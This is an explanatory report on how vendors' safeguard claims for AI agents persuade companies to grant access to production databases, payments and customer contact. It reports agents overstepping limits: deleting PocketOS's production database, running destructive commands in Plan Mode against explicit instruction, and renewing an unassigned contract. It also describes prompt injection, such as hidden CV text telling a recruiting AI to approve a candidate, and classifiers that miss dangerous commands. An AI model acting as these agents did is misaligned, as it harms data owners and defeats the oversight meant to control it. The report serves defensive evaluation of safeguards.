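# How vendor guardrail claims are used to justify giving AI agents access to critical business systems

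## What agent safeguards are and how a claim about one can unlock access

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only replies in text. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as settling a customer's complaint. The model picks a tool (look up the order, issue a refund, send an email) and fills in the details, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model stops. Vendors are the companies that sell agents, and deployers are the organizations that connect agents to their own systems.

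Vendors advertise safeguards, which they usually call "guardrails", along with their agents. A safeguard is any measure that someone puts forward as preventing or limiting harmful actions. A safeguard claim is a vendor's public statement that such a measure exists or works, whether in an advertisement, documentation, a test report or a salesperson's answer. Some deployers rely on these claims when they decide what an agent may access. The licensing effect occurs when a deployer grants access because of a safeguard claim and would have refused it without the claim.

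### What an agent can reach

An agent needs a credential to act on a system. This is a password, key or token that gives its holder access. The system checks the credential but usually cannot check whether the agent's action is sensible. Many developers now connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. The protocol saves developers from writing a new connection for each tool, but how much an agent can do through the connection still depends largely on its credential.

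Least privilege, an old security engineering rule for credentials, means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with the American, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies, gives a hypothetical example of what can happen when a company breaks this rule. The company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every step. Engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a party with few rights gets a party with many rights to act for it.

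Businesses usually consider refusing agents three kinds of access: production databases, authority over payments, and unsupervised contact with customers. Production databases hold a business's live records, not test copies, and an agent that can write to one can often delete from it too, which is how the software company PocketOS lost data. Authority over payments lets an agent send out money that the company may not get back. Unsupervised contact lets an agent send a customer a promise or an insult before any employee has read it. In all three cases, the agent can cause immediate harm outside itself that is hard to undo. OpenAI tests for similar risks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, gives separate scores for accidental data destruction, financial transactions and high-stakes communication. The five governments' agencies go further than most vendors,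 advising organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

### Five kinds of safeguard

A safeguard has to deal with both the model's own mistakes and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads as part of its work, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. He explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whereas a database can keep commands apart from data. For that reason, he thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the weakness.

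The easiest safeguard to add is a written instruction, such as "never delete customer records" or "refunds above $50 require approval". It can cover anything a person can put into words, but it is an advisory rule, meaning that the model is asked to follow it and can fail to. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how often that happens. They ran agents on simulated airline bookings, in-car assistance and medical records, put the full list of rules in the agent's instructions, and recorded every action that broke a rule a program could check. Between 20% and 78% of task runs contained at least one violation, with the highest rate on medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. On the airline tasks, the rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with the newer GPT-5. Both models are now well behind the best, so current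 ones would probably do better. But when a model does break a rule, the instruction alone cannot block the action. For example, one airline rule forbade cancelling a flight that the passenger had already taken. The booking tool did not check for this, so an agent that overlooked the rule could cancel the flight anyway.

Developers can also train the model itself to avoid harmful actions. This training applies wherever the model is used and requires no setup by the deployer, but it cannot include a company's internal rules. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions against overwriting data, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid doing so without them. In a test that placed a user's own changes in the agent's way, the flagship version scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, down from 0.88 for its predecessor. Resistance to prompt injection, however, has improved a great deal. According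 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of hidden-instruction attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in one model generation, so roughly one attack in 480 succeeded, compared with one in 27 before. An attacker who can try thousands of times would still expect some successes. Training, like instructions, provides no backup if the model errs.

A classifier is a second model that screens what goes into the agent or what the agent is about to do. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in a controlled study. Anthropic's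 earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the classifier is likely to miss risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the environment. The lack of context is a concern for companies deploying the agent, because the vendor has never seen their systems. Filters that search for known attack phrases are weaker still, because attackers can keep rewording their attacks. David C warns buyers against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

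A human approval prompt pauses the agent until a person agrees to the next step. It can in principle stop anything the person understands, but people tire of it, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see. In the same study, Anthropic had paid testers work through a coding session in which one harmless prompt was swapped for a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it, under 14%, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer looking at a live database, and Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session. People seem to look harder at rarer and larger questions, as the same users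 turn down 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

The strength of an approval safeguard also depends on who decides when the prompt appears. In OpenAI's products, the rules about when to ask for confirmation are part of the model's instructions, which the model may not always follow. GPT-5.6's flagship version scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions and 0.99 on confirming high-stakes messages. These are good scores, but in one or two of every hundred test cases the human check may never have happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide in advance when approval is required.

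Unlike all of these, permissions enforced by the connected system are enforced controls, meaning limits applied outside the model that hold whatever the model does. Examples include a credential that can only read a database and a refund tool that rejects any amount over $50 unless a manager's approval is attached. If the model attempts an action that exceeds a limit, the system refuses it and returns an error. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 safety and security requirements for their three agents and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%, nearly always with a simple check such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. With the checks in place, violations of those rules fell to zero. The design guarantees that result, since the code rejects every action that breaks a rule. The experiment did measure task completion, and agents finished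 at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, perhaps because the error messages showed them what to try instead.

Enforced controls also have limits. The requirements that Hong and colleagues could not put into code concerned tone, invented facts, and what counts as a customer "explicitly" asking for compensation, among other things. These issues arise mostly when an agent talks to people. A permission can stop an agent from paying a refund but cannot easily stop it from promising one, so deployers have to rely most on advisory rules and classifiers when an agent deals with customers. Permissions that are too broad also fail to prevent misuse. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the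 logs without any control failing, because its permissions allow it to.

### From the claim to the grant

The word "guardrail" covers all five kinds, from a sentence in the instructions to a locked-down credential. A buyer who reads that an agent "has guardrails against destructive actions" therefore cannot tell what will happen when the model gets something wrong. The licensing effect starts with this ambiguity. The reasoning is that the vendor says its safeguard blocks harm, so the risk is low, so the agent may have access.

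Each step sounds reasonable, and some claims are accurate as worded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorized transactions and data loss. This comparison doesn't give a failure rate or show how much damage a single failure would do in a deployer's own accounts. A buyer who concludes from "less likely" that the risk is low is assuming that both are low.

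The inference can fail on effectiveness, when the safeguard operates on a harmful action but doesn't stop it, as happened with Anthropic's classifier on about 11% of the dangerous commands in its study. It can also fail on coverage, which is the share of the routes to harm in a given deployment on which the safeguard operates at all. A filter that reads the commands an agent types can't stop a deletion the agent makes through a separate database tool, however well it scores on commands. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points to research in which models that were safe in what they wrote were not reliably safe in the tools they called. A buyer who has watched a demonstration of polite refusals may therefore have seen a safeguard that hardly affects the agent's actions. A vendor can test effectiveness in its own laboratory, but it can't establish coverage in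 advance because that depends on which tools and credentials the deployer connects.

A safeguard can be a sound reason to give an agent access, as Koch shows with the example of a purchasing agent. Its credentials reach only the purchasing systems. Before each order, software checks the supplier against an approved list. Orders above €5,000 (an illustrative figure) need a person's approval, and every decision leaves a record with a named owner. A deployer can test this arrangement by having the agent try to place an order for €5,001 without approval. If the system refuses, the deployer has good grounds for letting the agent place smaller orders with listed suppliers, but not yet for giving it access to payroll. This is sound conditional access because a tested control justifies a specific permission. In the licensing effect, a general claim is used to justify a broad permission, though nobody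 has tried the control on the systems in question. Anthropic draws a similar line around its own product, recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

The licensing effect resembles what economists call risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks and lose some of the protection. The idea is usually traced to Sam Peltzman (1975), who, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with American drivers taking more risks after car safety rules came in. The size of the effect is disputed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of it but thought the engineering benefits far outweighed it, and Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, found little or none. Winston, Maheshri and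 Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips, which is closer to Peltzman's view.

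## What vendors advertise and what their documentation promises

Vendors tend to describe a safeguard first in a short announcement that gives people a reason to switch it on, and then in technical documentation that explains how to configure it. The announcement often makes the stronger claim. Anthropic told Claude Code users in *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), a digest of new features, that in auto mode "anything destructive or suspicious gets blocked". In Anthropic's own study, however, the classifier behind that mode missed about 11% of dangerous commands.

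### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In April 2026 that agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose founder partly blamed Cursor's marketing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* quoted Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands or tool calls from altering or destroying production systems. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) repeated the allegation in the technology press.

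The phrase does not appear in the October 2025, May 2026 or current version of Cursor's security page, so the quotation rests on Crane's account. It best fits Cursor's hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work, such as just before a terminal command, and can block the next step. Cursor's *Hooks* lists gating risky operations, such as database writes, as one use. Customers have to write the scripts themselves or install someone else's. Cursor promotes several from partners, including one from the security company Snyk that looks for dangerous tool calls. If Crane meant hooks, the guardrail could stop a deletion only at companies that had set up a hook that does this.

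The security page always made more modest claims. Its main warning was about the allowlist, a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. Cursor had published the first version below by 26 October 2025, six months before the PocketOS deletion. Cursor's *Agent Security* included the second by 10 May 2026. Cursor still uses the third, and Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to software documentation, has a copy of it from 26 June 2026.

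| Date of copy | Cursor's wording | Advice on "Run Everything", a mode that skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | Cursor does not consider the allowlist "a security control" | Not recommended |
| 10 May 2026 | The allowlist is "not a security guarantee" | "Never use" |
| 26 June 2026 to the present | Run modes are "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" | None on this page |

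Cursor extended the warning from the allowlist to every run mode, including a new one called Auto-review. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), it made the change on 23 June and began to present Auto-review as the default at the same time.

Cursor advertised Auto-review in more favorable terms. In its release note, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor promised longer runs with "fewer approval prompts and safer execution". In its forum announcement, it wrote "while keeping execution safe". "Safer" may well be true, at least compared with a tired programmer clicking through prompts, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But "safe" is a much stronger claim and is hard to reconcile with "best-effort".

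Auto-review checks terminal commands, web requests and calls to connected tools in a fixed order, according to Cursor documentation copied by Tech Dev Notes. Anything on the allowlist runs immediately. Terminal commands that can work in a sandbox, which restricts file and network access, run there. Everything else goes to a classifier, which can allow the call, send the agent to find another approach, or ask the user. The sandbox's limits are enforced, but commands that must write outside the project folder or use administrator rights can't run in it. Those commands go to the classifier, as do calls to outside tools such as a connected database, so the actions with the widest reach depend on a model's judgment.

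Cursor has given different answers to users who ask about this on its forum. Two users complained about a pre-ticked box in the approval prompt that switches them from the allowlist to Auto-review when they click Run. In *Run mode not respected*, Cursor replied that Auto-review approves only low-risk commands by itself. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, it replied that run modes are best-effort and that the user should keep backups of any database the agent can reach.

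The default settings for new users are also hard to work out. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, a guide for business customers, says that Cursor asks for approval by default before any terminal command. A few paragraphs later, it names Auto-review, which runs many commands without asking, as the default. A security reviewer who stopped at the first statement would believe that a person must approve every command.

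That guide contains Cursor's clearest account of the limits of its guardrails. Cursor separates enforced controls from "steering" and places written rules in the second group, as "suggestions, not guarantees". It also warns that no security boundary separates the agent from the user's account, so the agent can delete any file the user can, although by default it has to ask first.

The sorting is inconsistent in places, though. Cursor's security page tells readers to block the agent from particular files by listing them in an ignore file, but its business guide calls the same file a convenience and "not a security boundary". Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* says the file can't restrict terminal commands or outside tools. Yet it lists both the ignore file and Auto-review under "deterministic controls", which it defines as hard boundaries, even though the entry for Auto-review mentions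 a "best-effort classifier".

Hooks are firmer because ordinary code makes the decision, but they cover only the cases their writers anticipated. Cursor suggests a hook that rejects DROP, the database command for deleting a table. That hook would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which the agent requested through a hosting company's web interface without using any database command. In its advice on sandboxes, NVIDIA recommends setting limits in the operating system, because an application can check a tool call before it runs, but control then passes to a separate program. Hooks can also crash, so Cursor advises administrators to set critical ones to "fail closed", meaning that a broken script blocks the action.

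In Plan Mode, the agent is supposed to read and propose, and to change nothing until the user agrees. Late in 2025 a user complained that the agent had run destructive commands in Plan Mode despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The company replied, in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, that the agent had ignored the mode's constraints. An agent can't ignore a permission check, so at least some of those constraints were probably advisory.

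### Salesforce, Snowflake and Postman

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has a coding agent called Agentforce Vibes with "command guardrails" that compare terminal commands with a list. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* advises customers to list only commands they have verified as safe, because adding a broad pattern, such as every command that starts with "git", increases the agent's autonomy. The list therefore works like Cursor's allowlist, and adding commands to it reduces protection.

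These guardrails inspect only terminal commands. Separate settings govern file edits and calls to connected tools, including those that change a company's Salesforce data. The guardrails have no effect in "Ask every time" mode, where a person sees every action anyway, or in "Bypass" mode, where every action runs. Automatic approval for calls that write to Salesforce is off by default, but the customer can turn it on. Even then, deploying and deleting require a person's approval unless the customer changes the setting for a particular tool. Requiring approval for these actions is a sensible default, but its protection depends on what counts as destructive. An update that replaces a correct price with a wrong one might go through without approval because it doesn't delete anything.

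Snowflake, which hosts companies' data and lets them analyze it, sells a desktop agent called CoCo that can run terminal commands, edit files and query the customer's Snowflake account. Snowflake describes this power as "an inherent property of the product, not a defect" and says that it stays under controls the customer owns. The main control is an approval prompt before consequential tool calls. It is on by default, but customers can bypass it for work they trust. They also decide what the account can reach. The prompt relies on a person to inspect individual tool calls, so it has the weakness that Anthropic measured in its testers.

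Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* also claims that Plan mode "restricts the agent to read-only operations". Cursor made much the same promise about its own Plan Mode. Snowflake may well enforce the restriction in code, but "restricts" could also describe an instruction to the agent. A deployer can check by asking the agent to change a file while in Plan mode on a test system.

Other safeguards filter the data sent to the model but don't restrict the agent's actions. Postman, which makes tools for testing the connections between programs, describes such filters in *Agent Mode enterprise features*. They remove passwords, keys and personal details before any text reaches the language model, and customers can add patterns for their own secrets. This reduces leaks, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a record, because the deletion request may contain no secret or personal detail to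 remove.

### What a credential does and does not authorize

All of these vendors let the customer decide what the agent's account may do. The fullest vendor advice on that decision is OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security. Its main point is that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what the organization has authorized it to do there. Similarly, connecting a tool does not give the agent permission to use everything the tool can do.

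OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. It notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, so every component would let the payment through. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do. An employee would probably recognize a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules, but an agent may reason that the renewal helps with its task.

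The distinction is only useful if something enforces it, since a payment system will pay whenever the credential is valid and the amount is permitted. OpenAI addresses this by tying authority to the task. When a person starts a task, the system issues a token that records who asked, which agent is acting and for what purpose. The agent exchanges that token for short-lived credentials, each good for one resource and action. It needs a new grant to make a new kind of commitment. OpenAI wants the limits enforced as close as possible to what they protect, so that the payment system itself checks the threshold. It allows a second model to review actions and flag doubtful ones, but warns that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

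The guide also has a useful measure for comparing deployments, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to decide. For example, if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve, it can't send a bad reply unaided, but it has already read the customers' records by the time the person reviews the draft. This maximum can also change after the deployer has given its approval. OpenAI notes that a connection that only reads data today may gain write access after an update, and says the new function should be held back until someone has reviewed it.

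Following this advice can be difficult. Crane complained that tokens from Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, could not be limited by operation or environment. If so, customers had no narrow credential to give an agent. The technical standards are also unfinished, and one of the documents OpenAI cites on how agents should prove their identity is an individual draft. Still, a company that sells agents is telling its customers that neither a working login nor a model's good judgment is enough to justify access.

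### Evidence about the model in place of evidence about the agent

Documentation can explain how a safeguard works without giving any sign of how well it works. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for that kind of evidence across the market. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 agents that were publicly available, usable for general work without programming skills, able to act with little supervision, and prominent by measures such as search traffic or the developer's value. These included Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and four of them sent substantive comments.

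Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a safety report that covers the agent and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Nine had no documented guardrails. The gaps were widest among the 13 business agents, for which 66% of the safety fields were empty. Sellers of tools for building agents, including Salesforce, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and said little about built-in protection.

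Buyers often find evidence about an agent's underlying model rather than about the agent itself. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long safety reports. Staufer and colleagues warn that these reports may give buyers and regulators "false assurance," because an agent's dangerous behavior also depends on its planning, memory, tools and policies.

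HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, shows how far a vendor's advertising and documentation can differ. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot adds the templates and the connections to customer records, and the business customer then chooses the tools and the events that trigger the agent. New agents require approval before each action by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A test that OpenAI ran on the model alone can't cover any of those choices. HubSpot hired a firm to try to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

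Reports on models still have some value. A model that resists hidden instructions better will probably do so in most products that use it, and an evaluator who studies three model families learns something about nearly the whole market. But these reports can't show whether Breeze, with a given customer's settings, will email the wrong person.

The index did not involve any testing, and an empty field means only that no public information was found. A vendor may have run good tests and kept them private or shown them only to large customers. The index also excludes agents that only write code, and its information stops at 31 December 2025, so some gaps may have closed since. Still, AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 13 of the agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy and that only the four named above disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. For most of the others,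 a buyer who relied on public sources had to trust the safeguard without seeing a safety evaluation.

### How to read a published block rate

When vendors do publish a number, it is often a block rate, the share of actions or attacks that a safeguard stopped. Cursor reports that its Auto-review classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, or about 40 in every 1,000. Those 40 could be all of the dangerous actions, half of 80 dangerous actions, or harmless actions blocked while every real threat got through. This rate measures how often the classifier interrupts the agent, not how well it protects the customer. A measure of protection has to be a share of actions already known to be dangerous, as Anthropic's 89% for its auto mode classifier is, and it should be reported with the share of harmless actions blocked by mistake.

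A vendor's figure applies only to the attacks or errors the vendor counted. The 99.79% figure in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers only hidden-instruction attacks by outsiders. It doesn't cover an agent that misreads its task and deletes the wrong thing, as happened at PocketOS with no attacker involved. OpenAI measures such mistakes separately, and its scores for them have been lower. A vendor can truthfully quote only the higher score, but a buyer worried about accidents needs the score for mistakes.

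The number of attempts matters just as much. At a success rate of 0.21% per attack, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9979ⁿ, or about 19% for 100 attempts, 50% for 330 and 88% for 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true probability could be lower, because an attack that has failed once may keep failing, or higher, because a patient attacker learns from each failure. For an agent that reads thousands of emails from strangers, the useful figure is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeded.

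Small tests can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is. If a vendor tried 50 attacks and blocked them all, it can truthfully advertise a 100% block rate. Yet a safeguard that fails 6% of the time would pass such a test about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out that failure rate. Tests also need to be repeated, because a classifier built on a language model can give different answers to the same question. Cursor ran its test cases repeatedly for this reason and treated a case that passed six times and failed four as a sign that its instructions to the classifier were too vague.

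The last detail is the configuration, meaning the model, mode, tools and extra safeguards used during the test. A rate that Salesforce measured with its command guardrails active would not apply to a customer in Bypass mode. Incomplete coverage also lowers the rate. Suppose a classifier stops 89% of the dangerous actions it checks, but checks only 60% of a company's dangerous actions because the rest go through a tool it doesn't cover. It then stops about 53% of the total (0.89 × 0.60).

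### The vendors' answer

Vendors can reply that they publish these limits and that configuration is the customer's job. The record supports the first point. Half a year before the PocketOS deletion, Cursor stated on a public page that the allowlist was not a security control. In its hardening guide, Cursor says that it secures the platform and that the customer sets the agent's controls and should never rely on a single layer. OpenAI likewise holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome.

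The division makes sense because a vendor doesn't know which of a customer's databases matter or who may approve a payment. An agent that asked before every step by default would also be slow and tedious to use, and Cursor reports that most teams prefer hooks that block dangerous operations automatically.

David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI, told Chandler that the industry uses the word "guardrails" to give customers the impression that it can eliminate risk, when guardrails are text filters or extra instructions pleading with the model. That fairly describes some safeguards, but vendors also sell sandboxes and permission checks as guardrails.

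The reply is weaker where the customer has to change the vendor's default settings. Cursor's hardening guide also covers Grok Bot, an agent that works on a hosted computer and can use a company's connected apps. Cursor recommends that administrators restrict the bot's network access, record its actions, and require approval before payments, outside emails and changes to production. By default, the bot can reach any network address and run commands with full administrator rights, and nothing records its actions. Most of the settings for enforcing rules across a company come only with the Enterprise plan, so a small firm may be unable to follow all of the advice.

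Even well-equipped customers discover the gaps late. Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring computer systems, gave hundreds of its developers an agent and only then noticed that it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, which also promotes the company's products, describes how it built a record of the agent's actions with Cursor's hooks and a 280-line script. Few firms the size of PocketOS could have built this themselves.

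Cursor's business guide explains that nothing separates the agent from the user's account, then says that for most enterprises the built-in approvals and hooks "provide sufficient control". The guide includes no test results to support this, and a hurried security reviewer could easily copy that sentence into an approval form.

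## How a safeguard claim becomes an argument for access

The decision to connect an agent usually involves a business owner (the manager whose department will use it) and a security team that has to agree. Long waits and high staffing costs gave the business owner reasons to want an agent at two neighboring English police forces, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire & Isle of Wight Constabulary. Their non-emergency phone line took over 800,000 calls a year, and the average wait at the busiest times could exceed 24 minutes. Hiring enough staff to cut the wait to four minutes would have cost £8 million a year, according to Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police*. The forces put an agent called Bobbi on their websites, and Salesforce, which supplied the software, reports a 97% fall in the cost of each interaction.

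A security team benefits little from such a saving, but it has to explain why it approved the agent if the agent does harm. Refusing means holding up a popular project, and it may not keep agents out. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people toward less governed alternatives, so a team that refuses may find employees connecting agents themselves.

Suppose a sales manager wants an agent to correct customer records, which requires a credential that can write to the production database. The security team asks what would happen if the agent deleted records by mistake. To answer properly, someone would have to list everything the credential can reach, try harmful actions on a copy of the database, and probably arrange a narrower credential. That could take weeks, whereas the manager can forward the vendor's page on guardrails the same afternoon. The vendor's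 claim then replaces the test, and often the narrower credential too, since there seems little point in restricting an agent that the guardrail will stop anyway. Instead of the manager having to show that the access is safe, the security team has to explain why a well-known vendor's safeguard would fail, usually without being able to inspect it.

Some marketing already contains the manager's argument. In a product announcement, Microsoft wrote that a filter for sensitive data in prompts increases "confidence in deploying agents for business-critical scenarios". An executive quoted in an article that Salesforce sponsored said that when trust is built into the platform, "teams can experiment continuously in production". In advice to leaders in regulated industries, Salesforce praised institutions that have stopped asking "Is AI safe enough for our industry?", a question that security teams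 exist largely to ask.

The department that gains from an agent often doesn't bear the consequences when it fails. The savings show up in its budget every month, while serious failures are rare and much of the burden falls on the engineers who restore the data, the lawyers, and the customers whose records are gone. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether agents are ready for deployment, notes that accountability can become ambiguous across business owners, security teams, model providers and several other groups. Vendors also have a stake in autonomy. Sierra, which sells customer service agents that connect to refund and account systems, charges only for successful resolutions, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. This gives Sierra a reason to make its agents good at the job, but also to want fewer cases stopped for a person to check.

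Most of this reasoning is inferred from the incentives, because few deployers publish their reasons for giving an agent access. Nobody appears to have counted how often a safeguard claim was the deciding factor.

### What deployers have put on record

Public bodies publish more than companies do, but they don't always publish how a safeguard affected the decision to approve a tool. Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies explain how a tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. According to a speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the form is mandatory for arm's-length bodies that deliver public services, while police forces are only expected to complete it. The forms describe safeguards such as those for the government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. The science and technology department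 (DSIT) states in that form that the language model runs in a private instance and that only people who can use the government's account can access the data. This description doesn't establish whether officials would have refused the project without the safeguard.

Bobbi is the best-documented case of an agent whose deployer publicly credited the vendor's guardrails. In Salesforce's *UK Police Forces Transform Citizen Support with ‘Bobbi’* (2025), Chief Superintendent Simon Dodds, who runs the two forces' contact centers, said that Agentforce let them give faster support "while keeping every automated interaction within safe and trusted guardrails". Mike Lattanzio, Thames Valley's chief information officer, called it "a trusted, well-tested platform". Superintendent Rob Brind told Salesforce that staff could use Agentforce internally "without the detailed development and testing work we were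 so used to". In City AM's *AI to answer your 101 calls, leaving 999 calls to humans*, Dodds said that the attraction was speed and that policing normally takes years to implement anything.

The forces did test Bobbi, however. Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* reported that more than 200 people tried it during development, including representatives of victim care groups. The forces also limited what Bobbi could do at launch. It answered questions from material they had supplied, couldn't take a crime report, and passed difficult conversations to a human operator. These limits, which were mostly the forces' own choices, are a better argument for the access than the word "guardrails". One serious risk remains, that Bobbi will fail to recognize someone in danger. Salesforce reports that Bobbi identifies at least one high-risk case every day but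 gives no figure for the cases it misses.

Williams-Sonoma, an American home goods retailer, came closer to naming a safeguard as the deciding factor. VentureBeat's *While everyone talks about an AI bubble, Salesforce quietly added 6,000* reports that the retailer's technology chief, Sameer Hasan, said Salesforce's "trust layer", a set of checks between the agent and the language model, was decisive in adopting Agentforce across the company's brands. The agents got substantial access. They use real-time customer information to reply without human intervention, according to a company announcement carried by Business Wire, and the retailer expected them to settle more than 60% of chat inquiries. Smarsh, which focuses on regulatory compliance, gave a similar reason in another article sponsored by Salesforce, saying it chose the product for the "context and control" its industry requires. But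 both companies were explaining why they picked Salesforce over other vendors. Without the trust layer, they might have bought a rival's agent and given it the same access, in which case the safeguard claim had no licensing effect.

Showing that a safeguard claim affected a decision requires a case where access was first refused and then granted. The US House of Representatives provides one, although it concerns an assistant that drafts and summarizes, not an agent that acts. In March 2024 the House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot. Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024) quoted the House's reason, which was the threat of leaking its data to cloud services it had not approved. Eighteen months later the House reversed the decision and announced up to 6,000 licenses. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) quoted the announcement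 as promising "heightened legal and data protections" and reported that one version could connect to staff email and files. The promised protections addressed the House's original objection, so they probably contributed to the reversal.

The House also had evidence of its own by the time it changed its mind. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes more than two years of work that included reviews of several AI tools and a trial of ChatGPT in dozens of House offices. Technical staff had also been testing the Microsoft products since June.

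The Senate has also approved Copilot, along with assistants from Google and OpenAI. The approval memo, published in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, cites Microsoft's secure government cloud and "the same controls that safeguard other Senate data". It says Copilot Chat can't search email, shared folders or internal drives by itself and sees only what a user puts into a prompt. If that limit holds, a failure can expose only what users chose to share.

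A vendor's claim can also become the customer's reason in privacy paperwork. European law requires a data protection impact assessment before an organization handles personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a template for public bodies that want to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, with sample answers written in the customer's voice. On the threat of outside attackers, the sample answer says that "we" have considered the risk and "are confident that Microsoft provides" ways of managing identity and access to reduce it. Microsoft repeatedly reminds customers that they must carry out the assessment themselves and adapt the text, but an official short of time could keep the statement of confidence without checking that it is justified. On the risk that employees see files they shouldn't, the sample answer instead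 begins "We will ensure that appropriate access controls are in place", because that risk depends on the customer's own permissions and Microsoft can't vouch for them.

NHS England, which runs a shared Microsoft system for health organizations, reached a different conclusion about agents. In its *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for agents built with Copilot Studio, it listed Microsoft's protections among its controls, including one against prompt injection. It still considered it "more likely than not" that someone would exploit autonomous agents or that they would make unauthorized decisions, and it rated the possible harm as serious and the overall risk as high. It rated the remaining risk as low only after deciding to block the connector that lets agents start work without a person, with exceptions only by separate approval. The low rating depends on an enforced control that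 NHS England can check, and NHS England did not treat Microsoft's claims as enough to justify the access.

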